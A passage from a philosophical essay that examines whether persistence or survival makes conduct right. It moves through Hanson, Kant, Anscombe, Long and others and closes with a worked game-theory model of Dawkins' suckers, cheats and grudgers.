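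The forum post summarising the talk contains a sharper objection. If a culture that doesn't reproduce gives way to one that does, selection is working normally, so from whose point of view is there a problem? Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would be lost, just as Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement. This is a good reason to worry about drift, but it means that he wants his culture to last because he values what it contains, which is different from the view that lasting makes a culture right.

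His advice is nonetheless close to that of people who do hold the view. In *For Long-Term Influence, Pick A Side*, he argues that people who try to help everyone equally will gradually disappear. Everybody belongs to families, nations, professions and religions that compete with others of the same kind. Someone who helps everyone equally strengthens their own groups' rivals, so fewer people in the future will be inclined to help that way.

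Suppose half of a population gives a tenth of its resources to everybody in equal shares, while the other half gives nothing. Children adopt their parents' attitude to giving, and people have children in proportion to their resources. Everyone receives the same gifts, but only the givers lose a tenth of their own resources, so they have about 10% fewer children each than the others. After ten generations they are about a quarter of the population, and after twenty about a tenth. The result depends heavily on how attitudes pass from person to person, however. If the givers could persuade one in twenty of the other half's children in each generation, they would stay at about half. Hanson also remarks that ordinary morality probably did survive selection, because associates rewarded people for acting morally.

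Hanson (2026) has continued the series this autumn. In *Directed Culture Trials*, posted on 15 October, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find some way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. He begins *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, posted a day later, by remarking that individuals often have good reasons to indulge in delusions, such as superstition or a belief in their own destiny. The theory of drift gives one reason to prefer evolved morality to folk morality, since morals that selection has shaped at least have a record of keeping people alive.

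### The persistence test

The LessWrong essay on persistence ethics goes further and treats ethical conduct and strategically rational conduct as the same thing, on the grounds that selection eventually removes anything less than the best strategy. It uses the argument about the childless sect against antinatalism, radical pacifism and the movement to shrink the economy. For example, it argues that a country that disarms won't bring about world peace, because armed countries will replace it. The essay also suggests, as an optimistic possibility, that much of what people call moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, spread because it made societies stronger.

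The essay also proposes a test, which is to look for moral progress, in the ordinary sense, that seriously weakened the society that made it, and see what happened to that society. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, are a strong candidate. Their ancestor Nunuku forbade killing in quarrels, and the islanders kept his law for centuries. In 1835 about 900 Māori from the mainland arrived with guns. The Moriori held a council, and the elders insisted on keeping the law. The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. The Moriori population fell from some 1,700 before the invasion to about 100 by the 1860s.

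Nunuku's law had probably helped the Moriori survive until then, since feuds can be disastrous for a few thousand people on a small island. If persistence makes conduct right, the law was right for centuries and became wrong when a ship arrived, although the Moriori's conduct had not changed. A persistence theorist can accept this, because different conduct lasts in different conditions. But then the test cannot count against the theory, because anything that fatally weakens a society is by definition not moral progress. The test is useful only for the reliability claim, which needs an independent idea of moral progress. The Moriori are a counterexample to that claim unless it allows exceptions.

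The essay's second test concerns animals. If societies extend moral concern only to those who can bargain for it, animals will never receive full concern, because they cannot strike or sign agreements. If people gave up factory farming before they had a cheaper way to produce meat, that would count against this theory.

### Morality as what makes cooperation work

Other philosophers tie morality to its evolutionary history without saying that whatever survives is right. Sterelny and Fraser (2017) argue in *Evolution and Moral Realism* that moral truths are facts about which norms support stable cooperation. On their account, a moral maxim is true if it belongs to a near-optimal set of norms, meaning a set that, if people adopted it, would help produce large benefits from cooperation and distribute them fairly enough to keep almost everybody cooperating.

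Unlike on the persistence view, a norm can belong to such a package even if nobody has ever kept it, and may not belong even if it has lasted for a thousand years. Sterelny and Fraser compare moral thinking to ancient astronomy. People who thought the sun went round the earth could still navigate and keep a calendar, because they had noticed real patterns in the sky. Similarly, people can see that cruelty damages cooperation even if they explain this by a false religion. Burning witches, by contrast, never prevented a crop failure, however long people did it.

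Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways in which people come to hold better norms. People notice how their acts make others feel, they see how neighbours with different norms get on, and groups with better norms outcompete other groups. Only the last is Hayek's mechanism. All three are unreliable, partly because norms have other uses. In a society where men and women may not talk to each other, anyone who breaks the rule will be suspected, so individuals have a reason to conform even though the rule prevents useful cooperation. Powerful people also shape norms to suit themselves. Sterelny and Fraser think moral thinking may have tracked the facts better among small, fairly equal bands of foragers than in the first states. Yet states displaced foragers over most of the world, so on this account the less accurate morality may have lasted.

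The account depends on how strongly fairness and stability are linked. Baumard, André and Sperber, in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, explain the link by partner choice. People who offer too little find nobody to cooperate with, and people who offer too much get exploited, so the best strategy is to share burdens and benefits impartially. That works when partners are free to leave, but slaves aren't. If a society could exploit a small, powerless minority forever without losing the cooperation of the rest, its norms might be stable and still unjust. Gauthier's morality of mutual benefit has the same problem. Sterelny and Fraser conjecture that if human psychology were different, and cooperation were possible only with wide support for cruel punishment, our moral response to cruelty would be different too. They count this in their theory's favour because it suggests that moral opinions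 respond to the facts, but many people would say that cooperation in such a world would require something terrible. Veit (2026), in *Why Socio-Political Beliefs Trump Individual Morality*, adds that a morality which evolved for cooperation can still motivate violence, because its dispositions usually promote cooperation but don't always.

Philip Kitcher's version, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), makes moral truth depend on progress. He thinks people invented ethics, at least tens of thousands of years ago, to deal with the conflicts that arose because they cared about one another only up to a point. He sees ethics as a kind of social technology, and a change as progress if it helps ethics do this job better. On his view, a moral claim is true if people would adopt it in the course of progressive changes and keep it through all later progressive changes.

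In this definition, a rule's survival counts only if the rule lasts through *improvements*. A rule that survives because a tyrant enforces it does not become right by surviving. Kitcher therefore avoids the worst results of the persistence view, but he needs a separate account of progress. That account is less clear in modern societies than in small bands, because ethics has acquired new functions that can conflict, and different societies might not all progress towards the same rules.

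### Huxley's and Moore's objections

The biologist Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked this approach in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He argued that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution may explain how people came to have good and bad tendencies, but it gives no new reason for preferring the good ones. "Fittest" means only best suited to the conditions, so if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest would be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley thought moral progress consists in fighting natural selection, and he later compared civilisation to a garden that lasts only as long as somebody keeps out the weeds and the frost. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Socialism* (Defant, 2026) makes a similar point: disease is natural, but people work hard to prevent it.

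Huxley's objection succeeds against anybody who wants to leave human affairs to unrestrained competition, but persistence theorists need not want that. A society whose members protect one another may well outlast one whose members don't. Huxley admitted in a note to the lecture that the ethical process is part of the cosmic process, as the governor of a steam engine is part of the engine, so morality need not oppose survival. The garden analogy still raises a problem for the view, because the gardener chooses roses over nettles even though nettles would last longer, and he wants the garden to last because he wants roses.

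In *Principia Ethica*, Moore objected that the survival of the fittest is only the survival of the fittest to survive, and that Spencer never made clear whether "more evolved" meant the same as "better". If it did, asking whether more evolved conduct is better would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But the question isn't pointless, and Spencer asked it himself when he wondered whether evolution had been a mistake.

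Hanson replies in *Neo Social Darwinism* that this criticism applies no more to evolutionary ethics than to any other concrete claim about what has moral value. He has a point. Moore's question is as much a problem for a utilitarian who says that "good" means "increases happiness", since one can ask whether it is really good to increase happiness. A persistence theorist can also give up the claim about meaning and say that rightness consists in persistence, as water consists of H2O.

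Chemists accepted that water is H2O because this explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. If rightness is persistence, then persistence would have to explain equally well why some acts are right and others wrong. It explains fairly well why honesty and parents' care for children are right, since both help a society to last. It explains very badly why slavery is wrong, since slavery lasted for thousands of years in many of the most successful societies, and why wars of extermination are wrong, since some removed their victims for good.

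A reader of *Neo Social Darwinism* pointed out that cultural evolution taught people physics as well as morals, but the truths of physics don't depend on cultural evolution. Someone who accepts the comparison can still take a moral tradition's survival as a sign that it is correct, just as a long-lived theory in physics is more likely to be correct.

### What has to last?

"What lasts" can refer to genes, persons, groups or ideas, and one of these often lasts without the others. A soldier who dies to save his city does not last, but the city does. Suppose the cheating trader leaves ten children, who all become farmers, while an honest trader dies childless after training twenty apprentices. The cheat did better if genes have to last, but the honest trader did better if ways of trading do. The Shakers have almost died out as a community, but people still copy their furniture and sing their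 hymns. The descendants of the Moriori still honour Nunuku's law.

Even when a lineage survives, its members may not fare well. Stephen remarked in *Social Rights and Duties* that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. There are roughly a billion pigs alive, far more than there are wild boar, so if success means the survival of a lineage, farming has been a great success for pigs, even though most of them live in sheds.

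In *For Long-Term Influence, Pick A Side*, Hanson gives part of an answer, which is that the unit has to include everything it needs to reproduce. A literary circle can't keep its favourite style alive unless families go on producing readers, a nation protects them and industries feed them. This rules out a sect that forbids children and recruits nobody. But it permits a celibate monastery that draws its monks from large families in nearby villages, since the villages and the monastery last together. It would also permit a landlord class that lives off peasants for a thousand years, as well as the many parasites that have lived off their hosts for far longer.

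Hanson's condition therefore excludes arrangements that can't last, but it gives no way to choose among the rest. Most people belong to dozens of lasting units whose interests conflict. A woman deciding whether to hide a neighbour from the secret police can ask what would help her family to last, or her nation, or the practice of protecting the innocent, and get different answers. To choose, she has to decide which of the three is worth preserving, and she can't work that out from which of them would last.

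### Right after the fact

If an act is right because the conduct it is part of actually lasted, nobody can tell at the time whether it is right. *The Spectator*'s example of Socrates shows how long the wait can be. Athens executed him in 399 BC and lost its independence to Macedon within eighty years, but people still read about his ideas 2,400 years later. His accusers could not have known this, and someone judging the case fifty years later would still have known very little of it.

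Winners could also make themselves right. Suppose a conqueror kills everyone who might have overthrown him, and his dynasty and its customs last a thousand years. On this view, the killings helped make his rule right. If he had spared a few people, and they had rebelled and won, his rule would have been wrong. It is hard to believe that whether a massacre is wrong depends on how thorough it was.

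As with welfare, one can switch from actual to expected results and say that conduct is right if it is likely to last. This gives people some guidance, but the guidance can be awful. If a rebellion has one chance in ten of bringing the conqueror down, his customs are likely to last, so on this view the townspeople should adopt them and report the rebels.

Defenders usually reply that conquest and terror do not last. Hanson says that an evolutionary analysis does not obviously recommend war, racism or genocide. Such acts provoke retaliation, the victims might have made better allies, and a culture may do well to stay committed to its principles even when it could gain by betraying them. These reasons are sensible, but they are predictions, and he admits that he can't guarantee that the analysis will never recommend such things. People who think genocide is wrong whether or not it benefits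 those who commit it will find this admission decisive against the view, even if they agree with Hanson that it rarely does.

### Survival as a condition of other aims

The best reply to these objections is to give up the claim that lasting makes conduct right, and to argue instead that almost any other aim depends on what lasts. This is Hanson's main argument in *Neo Social Darwinism*. People who want to promote something long after they die, whether liberty, chess or the welfare of animals, have to promote things now that will either last until then or produce other things that do. Since natural selection is the best theory of what lasts, they should use it to plan. Hanson says this leaves people free to choose their ultimate aims.

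The reply avoids Moore's objection because it doesn't define "good". It also meets Huxley's objection, because people who want to resist nature still need to know what can survive, as a gardener who wants roses needs to know about frost. And if the members of the sect that dies out wanted a world with fewer births, the reply shows their mistake, since they leave no one to pursue that aim. But it treats survival as a means to other ends, and people can sacrifice too much of what they value in order to survive.

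To see how much value is worth giving up to last longer, suppose a society can choose between four ways of life. Each produces a fixed amount per century of whatever the society's members rightly value, and has a fixed risk of ending in any century. A way of life with a 10% risk lasts ten centuries on average, so the expected total is the value per century divided by the risk.

| Way of life | Value per century | Risk per century | Average duration | Expected total |
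| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open and trusting | 10 | 10% | 10 centuries | 100 |
| More guarded | 6 | 5% | 20 centuries | 120 |
| Permanent garrison | 1 | 2% | 50 centuries | 50 |
| Tyranny | −2 | 1% | 100 centuries | −200 |

The society does best to become more guarded, which shows that Hanson is right to take survival seriously. It would do badly to become a garrison, which lasts more than twice as long but has little left worth preserving. The tyranny is the worst of the four because it lasts so long, yet it would be the best if lasting made a way of life right.

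Survival is not always necessary for achieving an aim. Some aims can be completed, as when doctors eradicated smallpox in the 1970s and the campaign could then close. Someone who dies rescuing a child has achieved what she was trying to do. Aims that do need a long future usually need only that *somebody* keeps pursuing them. A person who wants less suffering in the world can be content if strangers with different ancestors and a different religion reduce it. Hanson thinks the people most likely to promote an aim in future are people like those who promote it now. This may often be true, but it is a generalisation about how values spread, and persuasion has often passed values between people of different ancestry and religion.

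Hanson expects that people who plan this way will come to treat evolving well almost as an ultimate end, because humans are not very good at telling their most important means from their ends. If he is right, that is a reason for them to be careful. Spencer described the same mistake in *The Data of Ethics*, with the example of a miser who works for money all his life without satisfying the wants the money was for.

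## The view that rightness does not depend on success

Someone who finds it absurd that a massacre could become right because it was thorough may conclude that no result, however distant, makes an act right. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known defence of this position in the 1780s and 1790s. He hoped right conduct would eventually turn out well, but thought people could know what is right without predicting the results.

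### Kant on the good will and the lie

Kant (1785), in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, begins by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. By a good will he means, roughly, the determination to do one's duty because it is one's duty. Other good things can make a bad person worse, as coolness makes a villain more dangerous. A good will keeps its worth even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything, provided the person has used every available means and not merely wished. Kant says it would still shine "like a jewel", and he compares its usefulness to the jewel's setting, which only makes it easier to handle and attracts people who know little about jewels.

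This is a claim about the worth of a person's motives, so it does not establish which acts are right. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper charges everybody the same price, even a child, because his business depends on it. He does what duty requires, but Kant gives him no moral credit. Consequentialists can accept much of this, since they too separate whether an act was wrong from whether the person deserves blame. They disagree with Kant about how to tell which acts are right.

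Kant imagines someone in difficulty who considers making a promise he doesn't intend to keep. Whether this is prudent depends on the consequences, and Kant admits that deceit may often be profitable. To find out whether it is right, the person should ask whether he could want everybody in difficulty to do the same. If they did, nobody would believe such promises, so his would not work. The cloth trader's cheating fails this test for the same reason, because it works only while customers trust traders.

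Moore also worried about what would happen if other people broke their contracts, but he was predicting that they would copy the trader. Kant's test applies even if nobody finds out what she did. Kant says he rejects the false promise because its principle could not be a law for everyone, not because of any disadvantage to himself or others.

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant objected that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He cited a German philosopher's view that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is chasing, is in our house. Constant held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. Kant (1797) replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* that truthfulness is a duty to everyone whenever a person cannot avoid answering. Even if a lie does not wrong the murderer,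 it wrongs mankind, because it does what one person can to destroy the trust on which contracts rest. In Kant's view, someone whose truthful answer leads to the friend's death has caused harm by accident but has not wronged the friend.

Kant also argues that someone who lies can be held responsible for the results, while someone who tells the truth cannot, whatever happens. Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, and the friend has in fact slipped out unnoticed, so the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says the law could justly blame the householder for the death, because if he had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house.

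The story shows that a lie can go wrong, but a truthful answer is far more likely to get the friend killed. Kant isn't comparing probabilities. He holds that bad luck counts against people who have done wrong but not against those who have done their duty, which helps his case only if the lie was already wrong. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, writes that the essay has put more students off Kant's moral theory than any of Kant's other writings, and that interpreters call it "grotesque" and "shocking".

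Kant's test may not even support the essay's conclusion. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) objected that Kant never thought to describe a lie as anything but a lie, and that his test is useless without a way to decide which descriptions of an act matter. Suppose the principle is "lie to murderers to protect their victims". If everybody followed it, murderers would stop believing the answers, but they would also learn nothing by asking, so the victims would still be safer than if everybody told the truth. A Kantian can therefore allow this lie and still hold that the duty not to lie doesn't depend on results.

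### Anscombe on deciding by expected consequences

Anscombe introduced the word "consequentialism" in the same paper, to name a doctrine she thought had corrupted English moral philosophy. She traced it to Sidgwick's claim that people are equally responsible for all the effects they foresee, whether or not they intend them.

Her example is a man who supports a child and can stay out of prison only by doing something disgraceful. If he refuses, the child loses his support. On Sidgwick's view, he is as responsible for that as if he had abandoned the child on purpose. He must therefore weigh abandoning the child against the disgraceful act, and may well choose the act. Once he reasons like this, she says, only the expected consequences will matter to him, and he could do something much worse if he reasonably expected little harm from it. If it then turned out badly, he could plead that he had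 not foreseen the results.

Pettit's version of consequentialism partly answers that last point. It judges people by what it would be rational to expect, so it doesn't excuse carelessness, but it does excuse somebody who calculated carefully and was unlucky. Anscombe thought that a man who does something bad is responsible for its bad consequences and gets no credit for the good ones, while a man who acts well is not responsible for the bad ones. This is close to Kant's view of the liar.

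She thought that consequences sometimes matter. Breaking a contract or taking someone's property is normally unjust, but it may not be unjust to blow up a man's machine if the explosion will divert a flood. Other acts, such as having a court punish a man who is known to be innocent, are unjust whatever the circumstances. She refused to argue with anyone who thought in advance that this might be an open question, because he "shows a corrupt mind". On her view, the trader might be free to break a contract to prevent a disaster, but could never frame a rival for theft, even to stop a riot.

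That refusal won't persuade an opponent, but she also gives reasons. The point of a strict prohibition is that fear or hope of consequences should not tempt people to break it. In the imaginary cases where someone must punish an innocent man or let thousands die, there are only two options, but nobody can know this in advance. For example, officials might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape. Moore could accept both points as reasons for keeping a rule, but he would still say that breaking it is right in the rare case where doing so is for the best. Anscombe would deny that such a case exists.

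She had already applied this to a real decision. In 1956 Oxford gave an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as US president. Anscombe (1956), in *Mr. Truman's Degree*, agreed that, given the conditions, the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, since the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. She still called the bombings murder, because they killed innocent people as a means to an end. She did not think that bombing a munitions factory as carefully as possible was necessarily murder, even if some civilians were certain to die. She also pointed out that the Allies had partly created those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender when Japan wanted to negotiate. A consequentialist could make this last criticism too, by counting consequences from an earlier date.

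Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, objects that Anscombe misunderstood the history of utilitarianism and how its long dispute with its opponents had changed it. Cremaschi also examines how far Anscombe's own view depends on divine commands. She thought that talk of moral obligation makes little sense without a divine lawgiver, and she advised unbelievers to ask what is unjust instead of what is "morally wrong". But she admitted that philosophers could not yet explain why a person needs to be just.

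In a newer objection, from *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley imagines a law student who supposes that courts make people pay for injuries because the people who caused them wronged somebody. Her teacher tells her that society calls such acts wrongful because it is useful for people to think so. The student wanted to learn which reasons for acting are good, but she has learned only which reasons are useful to believe in. An honest trader who asks a consequentialist why she should keep her word could get the same kind of answer. A consequentialist can reply, following Railton, that her promise gives her a real reason, and that good results explain why. Whether that satisfies her depends on whether she thinks the promise would bind her even without the good results.

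### Long's puzzle

If results don't make conduct just, it is puzzling that just conduct so often has good results. Long described this puzzle in 2002 and considered the possible answers. He rejected the consequentialist answer, that justice is whatever policy works best, for the reasons given in the section on fixed rules.

One alternative is to deny that what is just is also what is beneficial. The American philosopher John Rawls held that justice does not allow some people to lose their freedom so that others can enjoy greater benefits, and this view does not guarantee that justice will be beneficial. In reply, Long argues that people are plainly worse off where murder, robbery and arson are common, and that these crimes usually cause trouble for the criminals too. He also asks his audience which side of disputed issues such as gun control or free trade is more just, and which would have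 better consequences. He expects most people to give the same answer to both questions.

This second argument shows only that people *expect* justice to have good results. Opponents in the gun control debate may each think that both justice and the consequences favour their side, but they can't both be right about the consequences. They may be adjusting their forecasts to suit their principles. The argument about crime is better, although part of it is unsurprising, since respecting property benefits those who would otherwise be robbed. The benefits to third parties and to the person who acts justly still need explaining.

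A creator might have arranged the match between justice and good results. Perhaps God chose the rules of justice because they are beneficial, as Berkeley thought. Long asks whether the rules are then just because God chose them or because of God's reasons for choosing them. If God's choice makes them just, cruelty would have been just if God had chosen it. If God's reasons do, justice depends on good consequences after all. Alternatively, justice may not depend on its results, and God may have designed the world to tend to reward just people. Long answers that a God who could arrange a rough match could have arranged a closer one. He thinks any explanation of why a closer match was too much to expect would make it mysterious that the match is as close as it is.

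That last step is too quick. A cook who thinks two spoonfuls of salt would be too much can still have a good reason to add one. A believer could say that if honesty always visibly benefited the honest person, nobody could be honest for its own sake, and that if it never did, hardly anybody could keep being honest. But this story would fit almost any degree of match between rightness and success, so it needs independent support before it explains the degree we observe.

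Evolution is a more popular explanation. Cooperative people did better than others, so their descendants approve of cooperation. Long once found this promising, but he now thinks it explains only why people approve of conduct that helps them survive, not why that conduct also deserves approval. Sterelny and Fraser avoid this problem by treating moral truths as truths about which norms support cooperation, but this makes rightness depend on what the norms would achieve.

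### What a disaster would show

Long thinks people can use good results as evidence without first solving the puzzle. He compares good results to the scent of sandalwood, which shows that a log is sandalwood but doesn't make it sandalwood. Someone who notices no scent therefore has reason to doubt that the log is sandalwood.

The question "What if justice turned out to be disastrous?" is then ambiguous, and Long uses water to explain why. Given that water is H2O, if there were no H2O there would be no water. But if chemists *discovered* that there is no such thing as H2O, people would conclude that water is something else, not that the sea was empty. Similarly, a detective who thinks the butler is the murderer must accept that if the butler had been five thousand miles away, the murderer would have been too. But if she learns that the butler really was that far away, she will look for another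 suspect.

Now suppose the trader is a Kantian. She believes that keeping contracts is just because it respects people, and that just practices usually turn out well. If she is asked what she would owe her customers in a world where honesty ruined everybody, she can still say honesty. But if she *learns* that honest trading has ruined everybody in the actual world, she has to revise something. She might decide that keeping contracts as she did was not really just, that good results are a worse sign of justice than she thought, or even that she was wrong about what makes conduct just.

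How much she should doubt the practice depends on how reliable a sign of injustice disaster is. Suppose she was 90% sure the practice was just, and thinks 5% of just practices and 50% of unjust practices end in disaster. After a disaster, she should be only about 47% sure. If she thinks both kinds end in disaster equally often, she should stay 90% sure.

This is also why modern Kantians can, without being consequentialists, try to show that their principles don't require us to betray a friend to a murderer. A principle with such a dreadful result is probably not a true principle of duty, but that inference holds only if justice and good results really do match. Long thinks it is reasonable to believe in the match without an explanation, though if philosophers kept looking for one and failed, that might be a reason to doubt it.

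### Justice as part of a good life

Long finds part of the explanation in Aristotle and other Greek philosophers, for whom justice is a means to a good life by being part of it, as a chord is part of the Moonlight Sonata. Giving a lecture to become famous is a different sort of means, since one can sensibly wish for the fame without the lecture.

He adds the Greek idea that nobody can say fully what one virtue requires without considering the others. Suppose a hotel is on fire and a friend is trapped inside. Courage seems to require going in, and prudence seems to require staying out. But courage doesn't require stupid risks, and prudence includes an interest in living a life one can respect, as well as a long one.

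Long argues that justice and benefit depend on each other. A principle that required endless sacrifice would be unfair to those who had to follow it, so it would not be just. Injustice is a poor way to benefit oneself, because a life in which a person could not regard herself as admirable would not be worth living. If justice and benefit seemed to conflict constantly, we must have misunderstood at least one of them.

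The Greek answer may only redefine benefit so that nobody can lose by being just. Kant made this complaint about the Greeks in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). The Epicureans said that virtue is knowing that one's conduct leads to happiness, and the Stoics said that happiness is knowing that one is virtuous. Kant thought they had turned a real difference into "a mere contest about words". Anscombe found a "huge gap" in the Greek answer, because it needs an account of human flourishing that nobody could supply. She thought it hard to believe that a man who is hungry, friendless and in pain is flourishing, and noted that Aristotle had admitted this.

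The ordinary idea of a good life already includes something like justice, so the Greek answer is not just a play on words. Few parents would want their daughter to become a swindler, even a contented one who was never caught. But few would want her to be just and end up on the rack, so justice seems to be only one part of a good life. Hume's sensible knave, who rarely acts unjustly, is like a pianist who leaves out a few chords but still plays most of the sonata. The comparison with music doesn't show that he lost more than he gained, because it doesn't show that justice matters more than everything he got by cheating.

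Long doubts the Greek answer for a different reason. Once we have adjusted our ideas of justice and benefit to fit each other, it is unsurprising that they match, just as it is unsurprising that two witnesses who have compared notes tell the same story. But Long thinks the ideas roughly matched before any adjustment, and the Greek answer can't explain that.

### The argument from Austrian economics

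Long begins by describing benefit and justice before either is adjusted. He thinks that benefit, considered without justice, is roughly the satisfaction of people's preferences in the long run. Justice, considered without its consequences, is roughly libertarianism, on which nobody may use force against others except in defence. He argues that treating people as ends in themselves means giving nobody authority over anyone else, so governments have no powers that private citizens lack and may not tax some people to help others.

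Long then turns to the Austrian school of economics, which began in nineteenth-century Vienna and includes Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. Hayek pointed out that nobody can define money as round metal discs with a certain stamp. Something is money because people are willing to accept it in exchange. The Austrians argue that since economic terms refer to people's attitudes and purposes, we can work out the laws of economics by analysing those terms, without collecting data. They claim to show in this way that a libertarian society tends to satisfy its consumers' preferences, because what people are willing to buy determines what producers make. Long says that if this is the same kind of truth as two plus two equals four, nobody needs to explain why it holds, because the alternative is inconceivable.

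This solves the puzzle only if all its assumptions are true. Rawls and many others agree that people are ends in themselves but deny that this rules out taxing the rich to help the poor. Long counts most objections to libertarianism as objections to its consequences, but an opponent could say that respect for people already includes a concern for whether they can eat. Preference-satisfaction is also a doubtful account of benefit, especially when markets measure it, since they miss the strong preferences of a starving man with no money.

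The claim about economic laws is the hardest to defend. That two people who trade freely both expect to gain is nearly true by definition. It doesn't follow that they do gain, or that nobody else loses. If a dyer sells cloth to a willing customer and pours the waste into a river, the farmers downstream may lose more than the dyer and the customer gain. How often such harms occur, and how well private courts or agreements deal with them, is an empirical question. Mises and Murray Rothbard, whose books Long cites for the conceptual argument, each spend nearly a thousand pages on it. If their reasoning is sound, it also explains why justice and benefit go together, contrary to Long's remark that the match needs no explanation.

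### Kant's hope

Kant thought that we should not expect any necessary connection between virtue and happiness in this world. Whether people get what they want depends on their knowledge of nature and their power to use it, and a good will supplies neither. Yet he thought that virtue makes people worthy of happiness, and that in the best possible world everybody would be virtuous and happy in proportion to their virtue.

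In the *Critique of Practical Reason* Kant argued that we have a duty to promote this highest good, and that nobody can have a duty to promote something impossible, so we must assume whatever would make it possible. A finite person could only approach complete virtue over an endless time, so we must assume that the soul is immortal. Happiness can match virtue only if a God brings nature into line with morality, so we must assume that such a God exists. Kant called these assumptions postulates and said they are "not theoretical dogmas". People who take their duty seriously need to make them, but there can be no duty to believe them, and duty does not depend on them. Kant wrote in 1793 that morality, for its own sake, does not need religion at all.

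The postulates therefore don't predict that the trader's honesty will be profitable, and a cheat who dies rich is no evidence against them. Their weak point is the inference that people must be able to fully achieve the highest good because they have a duty to work towards it. This doesn't follow, since doctors have a duty to promote their patients' health even though perfect health is impossible.

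Kant (1795), in *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, conceded that experience often refutes the saying that honesty is the best policy, and replaced it with "Honesty is better than any policy". But he also held that in this world moral evil tends to destroy its own purposes, especially when evil people deal with one another, and so gives way to good, "though only through a slow progress". That is a version of the reliability claim, and the mutual ruin of evil people is not enough to make it true. The cheats who took over the market in the first section made one another poorer, but honest traders still could not return.

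## Whether parasitic strategies lose in the long run

Kant expected evil people to ruin one another. Many people similarly expect parasites to ruin their hosts and so themselves. Anyone who thinks that what lasts and spreads is right needs this to be true, because otherwise they would have to call a successful parasite's conduct right.

Some parasitic strategies destroy themselves. The cells of an ordinary cancer multiply at the expense of the rest of the body and then die with it. But by common estimates around 40% of known animal species are parasites, and lice and tapeworms have lived off other animals for many millions of years. Game theorists and biologists have worked out some of the conditions that determine whether a parasitic strategy lasts.

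### Suckers, cheats and grudgers

Richard Dawkins gave a well-known model of a parasitic strategy in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which dangerous ticks infest a species of bird. A bird can remove ticks from most of its body, but needs another bird to groom the top of its head. Dawkins called birds that groom anyone "suckers", and birds that accept grooming but never return it "cheats". If a population contains only these two types, cheats always do better, because they get the same grooming and spend no time giving any. The suckers die out, and the ticks may then kill off the cheats. Dawkins added a third type, the "grudger", which grooms strangers and birds that have groomed it, but never again grooms a bird that has refused to groom it in return.

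Suppose that birds meet in pairs for ten rounds, and that a bird loses 1 point each time it grooms its partner, which gains 3. Two birds that always groom each other each gain 20 points over the ten rounds. If a cheat, which never grooms, meets a sucker, which always does, the cheat gains 30 and the sucker loses 10. A grudger stops grooming any partner that doesn't groom it back, so when it meets a cheat, the cheat gains only 3 and the grudger loses only 1.

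| | Meets a sucker | Meets a grudger | Meets a cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sucker earns | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Grudger earns | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Cheat earns | 30 | 3 | 0 |

If 60% of the birds are suckers, 30% are grudgers and 10% are cheats, a sucker earns 17 on average, a grudger 17.9 and a cheat 18.9. Cheats therefore become more common. As they do, suckers decline fastest, because a sucker loses ten times as much as a grudger in each meeting with a cheat, and the cheats soon run short of victims. If a bird's fitness is 10 plus what it earns from these meetings, the cheats' share rises only to about 13%, in the ninth generation, and falls to 2% by the thirtieth.

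The cheats do much better if they start among 80% suckers and 10% grudgers:

| Generation | Suckers | Grudgers | Cheats | Average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 18 |
| 5 | 62% | 10% | 28% | 14 |
| 10 | 25% | 11% | 63% | 6 |
| 14 | 3% | 14% | 83% | 1 |
| 20 | under 1% | 40% | 60% | 4 |
| 25 | under 1% | 94% | 6% | 18 |

For fourteen generations cheats appear to be winning. Once the suckers have gone, however, cheats earn 3 from each grudger they meet and nothing from one another, while grudgers earn 20 from one another and lose 1 to each cheat. If a share *g* of the remaining birds are grudgers, a grudger earns 20*g* − (1 − *g*) and a cheat earns 3*g*, so grudgers do better whenever *g* is more than 1/18, or about 6%. If grudgers had started at only 1% of the population, they would still have been below that threshold when the suckers disappeared, and cheats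 would have taken over permanently.

The model has two possible outcomes, depending on the starting numbers. In *The Law of the Jungle* (1978), the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that the grudgers have a further advantage if the birds live in isolated regions. Some regions end up with only grudgers and others with only cheats. If the ticks are dangerous enough, the cheats die out in their regions because nobody grooms them, and grudgers from elsewhere can recolonise the empty land. A few cheats who wander into a region of grudgers make no lasting difference, because they are too few to pass the threshold.

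Dawkins had argued that selection between groups hardly ever matters. He agreed that it could happen in Mackie's example but stressed that it depends on isolation. He also offered a possible real case, in which a strategy wins for a long time but loses in the end. In most species males do little to feed their young, so a mutant female that produced only daughters, without mating, would leave more descendants than her rivals, and her line would take over. But her descendants would all be genetically alike and could not adapt when conditions changed, so the species would eventually die out. This may be why nearly all surviving species reproduce sexually.

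The victory of the grudgers is not secure either. When no cheats are left, suckers and grudgers behave identically, so suckers can become more common by chance. With the payoffs above, a lone cheat earns more than 20 once suckers make up more than 17/27 of the population (about 63%), and cheats can then return.

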